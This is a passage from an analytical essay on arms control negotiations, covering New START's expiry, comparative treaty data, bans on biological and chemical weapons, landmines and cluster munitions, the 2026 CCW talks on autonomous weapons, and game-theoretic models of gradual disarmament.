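The speech may have hurt Obama more in the Senate, where he needed 67 votes. Republican senators said they could not support cuts unless the remaining weapons were reliable. The administration first planned to spend $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, and in November 2010 it raised the figure to about $85 billion. It also promised to modernise the missiles, submarines and bombers, at a much greater cost. Jon Kyl, the senator who had bargained hardest for the money, voted against the treaty, but 13 other Republicans voted for it and it passed 71 to 26.

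A senator who thought that Obama wanted to abolish the arsenal had good reason to ask for proof that he would maintain it in the meantime. But the Joint Chiefs had made a similar demand in 1963, when abolition was only a phrase in a preamble, and so had Laird in 1972, when nobody was proposing it. American presidents seem to accept new weapons programmes to win support for arms treaties, whatever they say about the distant future. Obama's speech probably intensified the bargaining but did not cause it.

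In Berlin in June 2013 Obama offered to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, to a little over 1,000, but no agreement followed. Russia showed no interest, and its officials pointed to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. Those objections did not depend on the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons that Obama had set out in his Prague speech.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that the Kremlin had offered the previous September to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, though without inspections. Trump at first called this a good idea, but by January he was telling an interviewer "if it expires, it expires" (quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative) and promising a better agreement. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports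 that the United States had not replied to the Russian offer when the treaty lapsed. Trump wanted a new treaty that would include China.

In this case, the wish for a larger agreement displaced a limited one that was available. The lack of inspections in the offer made the loss smaller, because Washington would have had to take Russian numbers on trust. American officials had already judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Washington also had a military reason to avoid limits, since it now faced a growing Chinese arsenal as well as the Russian one. It might therefore have let the limits lapse even if it had not wanted a larger treaty.

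In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump had pushed beforehand for talks on "denuclearisation", but their declaration promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, points out that the declaration contained no timetable, ceilings or verification, and that Trump had turned down Putin's offer on the New START limits.

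Xi called at the summit for the prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China nevertheless refuses any limit on its own arsenal until the United States and Russia have made large cuts. It has about 600 warheads, and Portal Obronny puts the American and Russian military stockpiles at 3,700 and 4,400. A freeze would leave China permanently far behind, and equality at its present level would require the Americans to scrap more than four fifths of their stockpile. China also relies on secrecy to protect its smaller force from a first strike, so inspections would put it at greater risk than the others. These interests explain its refusal and would do so even if Xi had never mentioned abolition, though the goal gives China a respectable way to justify it.

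Smaller steps look more promising. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the three countries could warn one another before missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two. China notified the United States before test-firing long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, though no agreement required it to. A more ambitious step would be a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would probably stay under that number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so the cap would require little change from China. It would also do little to slow China's build-up, which is what the United States most wants to do.

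### Forty-three negotiations compared

Individual cases are easy to read selectively, and Nelson's dissertation is the main attempt to compare many of them systematically. It covers 42 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010 (43 if the two SALT I agreements are counted separately), all of which included the United States. Students collected documents on each negotiation and recorded its length, the goals and worries of each government, the terms of any agreement, and whether anyone later violated it or withdrew.

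Of the 43 cases, 35 (81 per cent) ended in agreement. Nelson sorted most of them by whether they dealt with nuclear weapons, conventional weapons, transparency measures such as inspections and data exchanges, or a combination of weapons limits and transparency.

| Type of negotiation | Reached agreement | Agreements later violated |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limits only | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Conventional limits only | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 with data |
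| Transparency only | 7 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Limits and transparency combined | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

In the dissertation's summary, Nelson writes that modest goals let governments reach agreement more quickly and easily, but that the results don't last as well. The data chapter does not support the claim about speed and ease. Most talks of every type ended within four years, with no significant difference among the types, and broader negotiations succeeded just as often. Nelson concedes that the figures do not show that narrow limits make agreement more likely.

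The evidence on durability is somewhat better. Nelson gave each agreement a point for being broad and another for each of six features, such as verification, data exchange and regular review conferences. Governments withdrew less often from agreements that scored four or more, and never from the three with the highest scores. But there were few withdrawals overall. The violation figures are just as fragile, since one more violation among the combined agreements would have raised their rate to 29 per cent, above the 27 per cent for nuclear limits alone.

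Later events have weakened this finding too. Nelson's model of a durable agreement was the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990, which had elaborate inspections. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2007, and it withdrew in 2023. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020. All three agreements relied heavily on transparency, but this did not preserve them once relations between Russia and the West collapsed.

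The coding has other weaknesses, some of which Nelson acknowledges. Only one person coded each case, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. The cases include the Baruch Plan but omit the general disarmament talks of 1955 to 1962, which produced several of the clearest failures of maximal proposals. The dataset counts Reykjavik as a failure and the INF Treaty and START I as separate successes, although some of their main terms came from Reykjavik. Most importantly, Nelson defines a broad treaty as one that covers many things and includes many checks, so a modest treaty can count as broad, and a government can sign a narrow one while declaring abolition as its goal. The dataset therefore does not directly test whether declaring a larger goal helps or hurts, but it is evidence against the common assumption that negotiators must keep their aims small to get a signature.

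### Whether arms control fails when it is most needed

Some sceptics think that no choice of goal can make arms control work between enemies. The strategist Colin Gray made the best-known version of this argument in a 1992 book subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argued that states arm themselves because of political conflicts. A treaty is out of reach while the conflict is severe, because neither side will give up weapons it thinks it may need, and unnecessary once the conflict eases, because both sides would reduce their forces anyway.

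*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, extends this case to a century of treaties, starting with the naval limits of the 1920s. Dodge argues that American officials repeatedly assume that rivals share their outlook, will copy their restraint and will keep their word. Moscow expanded its arsenal after the 1972 agreements, and American restraint in nuclear testing and modernisation after the Cold War did not stop China's build-up. In the foreword, Keith Payne adds that large public goals make governments reluctant to admit that the other side is cheating, because they have invested heavily in the promise of arms control.

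The dates of the main treaties are hard to reconcile with Gray's theory. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on the partial test ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow two weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan when Reagan signed the INF Treaty. A defender of Gray can correctly reply that relations were improving on each occasion, but if any agreement counts as proof that relations had already improved, nothing could count against the theory. Gray's argument also overlooks the common interest that Schelling and Halperin emphasised. Two hostile governments can both want to avoid an accidental war or a ruinous expense.

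The Soviet build-up of the 1970s suggests that a partial limit can push competition into whatever it leaves unrestricted. It is weaker evidence for Dodge's view that arms control lulls one side while the other cheats. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, so adding warheads to permitted missiles did not break it, and the United States had started doing so in 1970, before the Soviet Union.

Both sides of this debate also tend to judge a treaty by a single standard. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that people who seek disarmament, stability or advantage have different time horizons, and that an agreement's purpose can change over time. The ABM Treaty disappointed those who expected it to halt the growth of offensive arsenals, but it kept missile defences small for thirty years.

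The sceptics have a stronger case about cheating. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty and admitted the breach only in 1989. According to the United States, in 2008, the year before the Prague speech, Russia began testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. The Obama administration did not accuse Russia publicly until 2014. Payne's explanation is that a president committed to disarmament did not want to discredit it. That may be part of the reason, but intelligence agencies also needed time to be sure of what they had seen and to decide how much they could reveal.

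## Total bans on weapons: who signs and who stays out

In the limited nuclear treaties, abolition was a distant hope that negotiators could set aside when it got in the way. Other talks have produced treaties that ban a whole class of weapon. Nearly every country has formally renounced biological and chemical weapons. Critics of total bans complain that the states that matter most refuse to sign, and this is true of the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons.

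### Biological weapons first, chemical weapons later

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and germs in war but let states make and store both. In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in July 1969 it submitted a draft. According to Hansard, the government told the House of Lords that it was more likely to make progress if the two subjects were treated separately, and that the treaty's members would undertake to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Britain was therefore proposing a total ban on biological weapons as a partial step towards banning both.

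The Soviet Union and its allies replied in September 1969 with a draft that covered both chemical and biological weapons. According to the US State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, their delegate warned that a biological treaty alone might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned governments also disliked the British plan. *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), an American briefing note, lists their objections that settling the less important problem of biological weapons might lose them the chance to solve the more important one of chemical weapons, and that a treaty that left out gas might seem to condone it. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which made its support for the British plan look self-serving.

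The American delegate, James Leonard, answered these objections in August 1970, in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1970). He argued that armies kept gas because it worked at once and deterred others from using it, whereas germs acted too slowly for either purpose. A country that gave up germs would therefore have no reason to make more gas. Leonard also thought the Soviet draft unworkable. It did not define a chemical weapon, although industry used chlorine and phosgene, both of which had been weapons in the First World War. It also appeared to ban the tear gas that more than sixty countries used to keep order, and it gave members almost no means of detecting violations. The Soviet side had called American technical studies an excuse for delay. Leonard replied that one could just as plausibly suspect the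 sponsors of a defective treaty of wanting to avoid progress.

The dispute was about how much a separate biological treaty would hurt the chances of a chemical one. Suppose a state values a biological ban at 3 and a chemical ban at 10, and sees a 40 per cent chance of getting both by insisting on them together. Insisting is worth 0.4 × 13 = 5.2. Taking the biological ban now is worth 3 plus 10 times the remaining chance of a chemical ban, so it is the better choice unless that chance drops below 22 per cent. A state that saw an 80 per cent chance of getting both should hold out if a separate treaty would lower the chance of a chemical ban below 74 per cent.

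On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union abruptly stopped insisting that chemical and biological weapons be banned together and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its Article IX commits members to continue negotiating in good faith towards a chemical weapons ban, with no deadline, much as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear disarmament. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it found the controls inadequate, and China called the convention a "sham" because it left out chemical weapons.

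Signing the Biological Weapons Convention required little of either great power. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, which, according to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, improved the initially poor reception of the British draft. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for the next two decades, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992. The convention provided for no inspections; British officials had never believed that anyone could verify such a ban, and had preferred an unverified ban to none. The convention now has 190 members, according to NTI, but the Soviet case shows that a state can sign and still break the ban when nobody checks.

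The critics' fear about chemical weapons partly came true. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* includes a newspaper headline from nine days after the signing ceremony that described Britain as joining the United States in "barring" a Soviet ban on chemical arms. The chemical treaty took another 21 years, during which Iraq killed thousands of people with gas. But the biological treaty probably did not cause the delay. The negotiators' hardest problem was inspection, and Moscow refused until 1987 to let foreigners visit suspicious sites at short notice. The separate treaty also did not set off the American chemical build-up that the Soviet delegate had predicted. The United States produced no new chemical weapons until 1987.

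The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges members to declare and destroy their stocks and to admit inspectors to their chemical industries. One late obstacle was President George H. W. Bush's demand to keep 2 per cent of the American stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. He dropped it in May 1991, and negotiators finished the text about sixteen months later. They also got around Leonard's tear gas problem by allowing police to use tear gas but forbidding armies to use it as a method of warfare.

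The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the chemicals that members may sell to non-members, so a country with a chemical industry loses business if it stays out. The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Syria kept using gas after it joined, in violation of the treaty.

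The biological and chemical weapons conventions are total bans that negotiators drafted in forums that worked by consensus. Johnson says the biological treaty came about because Washington and Moscow had recognised that germs were not a usable military asset. By 1991 they had largely reached the same view of gas.

### Landmines

In the 1990s armies still routinely used anti-personnel mines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which members attach protocols on particular weapons, regulated them. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

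On 3 May 1996 governments agreed on a stricter mines protocol. Mines had to be detectable, and those laid outside fenced and guarded fields had to destroy or deactivate themselves. States could delay some of these requirements for nine years. About forty governments already wanted a complete ban, and campaigners considered the protocol a failure. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997.

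The governments that accepted a total ban on landmines negotiated their treaty outside the United Nations, and their rules for the final talks in Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes. The United States set several conditions, including an exemption for Korea and a nine-year delay, but withdrew its proposals after the other governments refused them. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas did not.

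The call for a ban does not seem to have kept countries out of the limited agreement. Campaigners demanded a ban throughout the talks on the 1996 protocol, yet the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea all eventually joined it. Some of them may have accepted limits partly to head off a ban. In Oslo, the ban's supporters may have lost the United States by refusing an exemption for Korea. But if they had granted one, other countries with dangerous borders would have asked for exemptions too.

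The treaty also appears to have influenced governments that never signed it. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The United States had used them on a large scale only once since Vietnam, in 1991, and in 2014 it limited their future use to Korea. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. The treaty does not account for all of these changes, because the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992 and several wars had ended.

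This restraint weakened when governments again felt they needed the weapon. Russia laid mines across large parts of Ukraine after invading in 2022. The United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine in November 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not release a state at war.

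All five departing members border Russia, which never joined. Suppose a government thinks having mines in an invasion would be worth 20 times as much as its good standing as a member. It will stay only while it puts the chance of invasion below 5 per cent. After 2022, the Polish and Finnish governments clearly thought the chance was higher. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, as did more than 150 other members, but most of those face no comparable threat.

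### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of these fail to explode on landing but can go off later when a civilian touches them. When the CCW's members could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a treaty on them, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. Forty-six of them declared in 2007 that they would prohibit cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Johnson sees this phrase as shifting the burden of justification to those who wanted to keep the weapons. It also left room for exceptions. The 2008 treaty permits some advanced munitions that contain fewer than ten small bombs, each able to detect a single target, which made it easier for European governments that owned such munitions to sign. More than 110 states have joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not.

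Those five governments were nevertheless willing to discuss a weaker protocol within the CCW. The draft of November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones after a long transition. The United States said the draft would cover more than two million of its own munitions. About fifty states, most of which had joined the stronger treaty, rejected it because they feared it would make cluster munitions respectable again. This is one of the clearest cases of supporters of a maximal goal blocking a limited agreement. Their concern for the norm they had just created was reasonable, and some of the old weapons were due for disposal anyway. But the major military powers still face no specific treaty limit on cluster munitions, which Russia and Ukraine have both used since 2022.

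The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 passed by 122 votes to 1, and more than seventy states have since joined. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, and neither those states nor any ally under American nuclear protection has signed. The treaty's supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier campaigns did with landmines, but so far no government has given up a warhead because of it.

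### Consensus talks and treaties among the willing

Governments that want a ban can seek an agreement that everyone accepts or go ahead without the holdouts. Universal agreement becomes harder as membership grows. The CCW has 128 members. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would object would be about 28 per cent (0.99^128). In reality, most governments follow their allies and few object at random. But a single determined opponent can block agreement, and it is usually a state that owns the weapon.

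A treaty among willing states can be much stricter than one that requires consensus, but it may miss most of the weapons. Suppose there are 100 units of some weapon and a few holdouts own 70 of them. A complete ban among the other states removes 30. A consensus limit that cuts every stock by a fifth removes only 20, but 14 of those belong to the holdouts. If the danger comes mainly from the holdouts, the weaker agreement does more good. If the ban also shames the holdouts into cutting their stocks by a fifth, it removes 44, including the same 14 from the holdouts. Supporters of the landmine treaty were counting on something like this pressure, and for about twenty years it largely worked.

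Limited proposals can also fail in consensus talks. In its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), the United States recalled that it had long wanted a binding CCW protocol on anti-vehicle mines, which the landmine treaty does not cover. Although the measure was modest and had the backing of the strongest military power, other members did not agree to it. The most recent CCW protocol, on unexploded ordnance, dates from 2003.

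### Autonomous weapons: from a ban to a mixture of rules

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. In April 2013 a coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and called for a ban on such weapons before armies deployed them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing the subject the following year.

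The campaign has since narrowed its demand. It now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar position. A menu on the page carrying Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* still has the older language in an invitation to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots", but it describes the campaign's policy as a call for human control over force.

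American policy changed much less. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) described the existing law of war as a robust and appropriate framework. In December 2021 an American official rejected any binding agreement to ban or regulate the weapons and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, as AFP reported in *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still not the right time to negotiate a binding treaty.

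On 4 November 2026 the Americans proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), they argued that governments could adopt voluntary rules faster and update them as technology changed, that a treaty would create separate law for the states that ratified it, and that autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians. They were objecting to treaty law and new prohibitions in general, so their arguments apply almost as well to a partial treaty as to a complete ban.

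Work on a voluntary text was also difficult. The expert group was mandated to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, spent about 15 hours in closed session on the draft. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, drawing on *The Washington Post*, reports that they removed a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a clause on ethics, and a provision for a person to check certain targets before a strike. So the two countries objected to some of the content as well as to the legal form.

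### The review conference of November 2026

On 29 October, before the CCW's review conference, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to start negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine that abstained. Seven countries, led by Brazil, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower schedule, with fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

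The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups join the debate. No other state backed the Russian demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Diplomats moved into closed consultations, and the majority then gave up one term after another. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty and blames both powers for the result, traces the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

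| When | What the draft asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first presumed to be a protocol |
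| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Members adopted the last version early on 21 November. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews. But the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

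### Whether the narrower request moved the holdouts

Russia shifted its position least. When the majority offered an instrument that might not be binding, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Its objections to even the weaker drafts suggest that the original demand was not the main obstacle. Russia is using drones with growing autonomy in Ukraine, and campaigners suspected it opposed the observers to avoid criticism of its conduct there. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept.

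The American case is less clear. Dropping the call for a complete ban had no visible effect on the United States, which rejected partial regulation in 2021 and again in 2026. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the General Assembly's resolution on these weapons in 2024, but the United States and Israel joined them in 2026. However, the later resolution asked for negotiations, and the United States had changed presidents in between.

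The treaty's supporters had narrowed the list of weapons they wanted to prohibit, but they still insisted on a binding treaty. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol. To a government that objects mainly to new treaty law, that demand was as large in 2026 as in 2013. When the majority finally left the legal form open, the United States accepted two years of work that might lead to a binding protocol, though it had asked for five years on voluntary rules. This is some evidence that the wording mattered to the United States, but it gave up little, since it can still block a protocol in 2028.

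Israel opposed binding rules before the conference and accepted the final text with everyone else. Nothing in its public position suggests that the campaign's narrower aims persuaded it.

The consensus rule and US military interests contributed more to over a decade of delay than the demand for a ban did. The United States would have had the same interests if campaigners had asked for regulation from the start. It may also suspect that regulation would lead to prohibition, since the petition still asks for a ban, but its published reasons do not mention this.

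Supporters of a treaty could now turn to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. The *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also notes that 66 UN members are not part of the CCW. A treaty negotiated through the Assembly could have well over a hundred members and include real prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. China's position is uncertain. It abstained in October, though Antena 3 lists it among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. Antena 3 also lists Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a binding law, while IBTimes UK counts France and Germany among those demanding a firm timetable for one.

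Governments could start negotiating a treaty elsewhere without abandoning the Geneva talks. Landmines are covered by both a weak protocol that includes the major powers and a strong treaty without them. But members of a new treaty might later refuse a limited CCW protocol because it permitted something they had banned, as states that had banned cluster munitions did in 2011.

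## Agreements in stages: when small steps hold and when they stop

The governments that accepted the Geneva compromise on autonomous weapons agreed to two more years of work without settling what that work should lead to. Many partial agreements are, like this one, steps in a longer process. Dividing a large reduction into steps can make it self-enforcing, because a side that cheats gains an advantage from one step but loses the benefits of all the later ones. But this works only while both sides want the later steps and expect them to happen.

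### How small steps enforce themselves

Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Once one has paid, the other has a reason to keep its money, so neither wants to pay first. If they pay in small instalments, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one instalment.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. Suppose A and B each have 100 missiles, and destroying one makes its owner worse off by 1 and the other side better off by 2. If both destroy all their missiles, each gains 200 − 100 = 100. But if they try to do it all at once, a side that secretly keeps its missiles avoids a loss of 100, and the other side has no later cuts to withhold in response, so both cheat.

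Suppose each side destroys 40 missiles in the first round and each later cut is 60 per cent of the one before, so the cuts are 40, 24, 14.4 and so on. The cuts end for good if either side cheats, and each side values a gain next round at nine tenths of the same gain now. A side that cheats in the first round saves 40 missiles but gives up later gains worth about 47 (0.9 × 24 + 0.81 × 14.4 and so on), so it does better to keep its word.

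More generally, suppose each cut is a fraction *r* of the last, and a gain next round is worth a fraction *d* of the same gain now. Honouring a cut of size *s* brings *s* now, *drs* in the next round and so on, for a total of *s*/(1 − *dr*). Cheating brings 2*s* once. Cooperation therefore holds if *dr* is at least 1/2. The first cut makes up 1 − *r* of all the cuts combined, so its share can be at most 1 − 1/(2*d*).

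| Value of a gain next round (*d*) | Smallest workable *r* | Largest first cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.5 or less | None | None |

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, proved that two sides cutting in parallel cannot go faster than this when losses and gains are proportional to the cuts. This is because the cuts are irreversible. If A could quickly rebuild its missiles, it could punish B by rearming, and two patient states could disarm in a single step. If A cannot rebuild, it can punish B only by withholding further cuts, so it must have some left to make. Lockwood and Thomas give disarmament as an example, since complex weapons may be hard to replace once destroyed.

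The process may also stop short of the goal. In another of their examples, each further cut is a bigger sacrifice than the last. With *d* at 0.8, the two sides begin with 40 per cent of the ideal reduction and never get past 80 per cent. They also show that if much of the benefit comes only on completion, gradual steps never secure that part, however patient the two sides are. This is a problem for anyone who values abolition mainly for the safety of having no nuclear weapons.

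Staged agreements are also harder to sustain when both sides can foresee the last step. Neither side has anything to lose by cheating on that step, so neither expects the other to honour it, and the same reasoning then undermines the step before. The model avoids this by letting the cuts shrink for ever, but missiles can only be destroyed whole, so real cuts must end. In practice, governments need another reason to complete the process, such as inspections or other dealings they do not want to lose.

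### What a shared end goal adds

Elections, wars and changes of leader can end a process even if nobody has cheated. If each side believes the next round will happen with probability *h*, cooperation requires *d* × *h* × *r* to be at least 1/2. When *d* is 0.9, lowering *h* from 1 to 0.8 reduces the largest workable first cut from 44 per cent to 31 per cent. The limit is 7 per cent when *h* is 0.6, and no cut is safe when *h* is below about 0.56.

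An end goal that both governments want can raise *h*, because each has a reason to resume the process after an interruption. A higher *h* makes a larger first step possible. This is the clearest theoretical case for stating a maximal goal alongside a modest agreement.

The argument fails if only A wants the goal. Suppose that after the first 40 missiles, each one A destroys is worth only 0.8 to B, less than the 1 B loses by destroying one of its own. The later rounds are then worth about −9 to B instead of 47. B could refuse to take part in them, but then it would lose nothing by cheating in the first round. A's declared goal therefore gives B no further reason to comply. If B fears that A will force the later steps on it, as Iran and North Korea feared, it may not sign at all. A would have to secure the first cut another way, such as through inspections with penalties or a side payment that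 it hands over only as B complies.

### Small steps as a test of intentions

So far each side has known what the other wants. The economist Joel Watson studied partners who do not know whether they can trust each other and who decide together how much to risk. His *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) examines a solution in which they begin with little at stake and raise the stakes over time. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), he found that two trustworthy partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

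Suppose A thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that B is sincere. Exchanging all 100 missiles at once is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40 to A. A trial exchange of five missiles risks very little, and if B's compliance proved its sincerity, A could safely exchange the other 95.

But an insincere B might honour the trial in order to cheat later. It would gain 10 by cheating on the five missiles, whereas honouring that exchange would gain it 5 and it could then gain 190 by cheating on the other 95. The stakes must therefore not rise too quickly. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson tested this idea by having people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and letting them divide the stakes between the two rounds. They reasoned that cooperation improves when the second round has larger stakes than the first, but not too much larger.

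Watson's stakes grow with each step, whereas the missile cuts in the earlier example shrink. A government has reason to start small if it doubts the other side's intentions, and to finish with small steps if it needs to keep something in reserve. A government facing both problems might begin with minor cuts, make the largest ones once it has some confidence in the other side, and then make smaller ones again.

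In experiments, gradual steps have not always worked best. Kurzban and Rigdon (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, compared small, rising investments in a partner with several alternatives, including a single investment, and got mixed results. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, found that gradual trust sometimes left people with less in total than a choice between trusting fully and not at all. Two sincere partners also forgo the gains from large cuts while they test each other with small ones.

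### Osgood's reciprocal steps

Charles Osgood set out GRIT, his strategy of unilateral conciliatory steps, in a 1962 book. The side that starts announces each step beforehand and invites the other to respond. If the other side does, the next step can be larger. His rules, reprinted in the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), also require the first side to continue for a considerable time even without a response. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* explains that the steps must be small and reversible so that a government can undo them if the other side takes advantage.

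Osgood's advice also applies to maximal demands. In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, Bunn (2023) writes that Osgood wanted the first step to come with a clear statement of a new, peaceful policy, but thought the invitation to respond should not specify a concession. In a tense relationship, the other side would probably consider any specific demand excessive.

The usual example of agreement in small steps began with President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, in which he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union did the same. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days and on the partial test ban within seven weeks. In the following months, each announced cuts in military spending and bomb material production, and modest troop withdrawals from Central Europe. Nobody negotiated these later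 steps in detail or verified them.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought the process stalled that autumn because Moscow began proposing steps of its own. Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood, while West Germany complained and an American election approached. The two sides had not agreed on where the process should end, so each new offer again raised the question of how far it should go. The Belfer Center notes that reciprocal initiatives continued under President Johnson, which Etzioni's account leaves out.

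Kennedy was also probably not following Osgood's plan. The Belfer Center says he knew Osgood's book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had already given both leaders a strong reason to reduce tension.

The method produced larger cuts in 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, destroy most of them and take its bombers off alert. Moscow responded with similar cuts, and Bunn calls the result the fastest nuclear reduction ever. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments wanted those weapons under tighter control, so neither had to believe in abolition to make the cuts.

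### Whether a partial deal drains support for the full aim

Campaigners often object that a first step may be the last, because the public relaxes once a government has done something, officials turn to other matters, and the agreement makes whatever it permits look respectable. A writer in Clinton St. Quarterly, for example, argued that the partial test ban's exception for underground tests had legitimised testing.

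In the running example, the partial limit is worth 6 + 4*q* to A, where *q* is the chance that it leads to a full ban. If *p* is the chance of getting a ban after refusing the limit, refusing is worth 10*p*. Ignoring side payments, A should accept if 6 + 4*q* exceeds 10*p*. If the limit by itself were worth only 1 to A, accepting would be worth 1 + 9*q*.

| Chance that the limit leads to a ban (*q*) | Accept a limit worth 6 if *p* is below | Accept a limit worth 1 if *p* is below |
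|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 55% |

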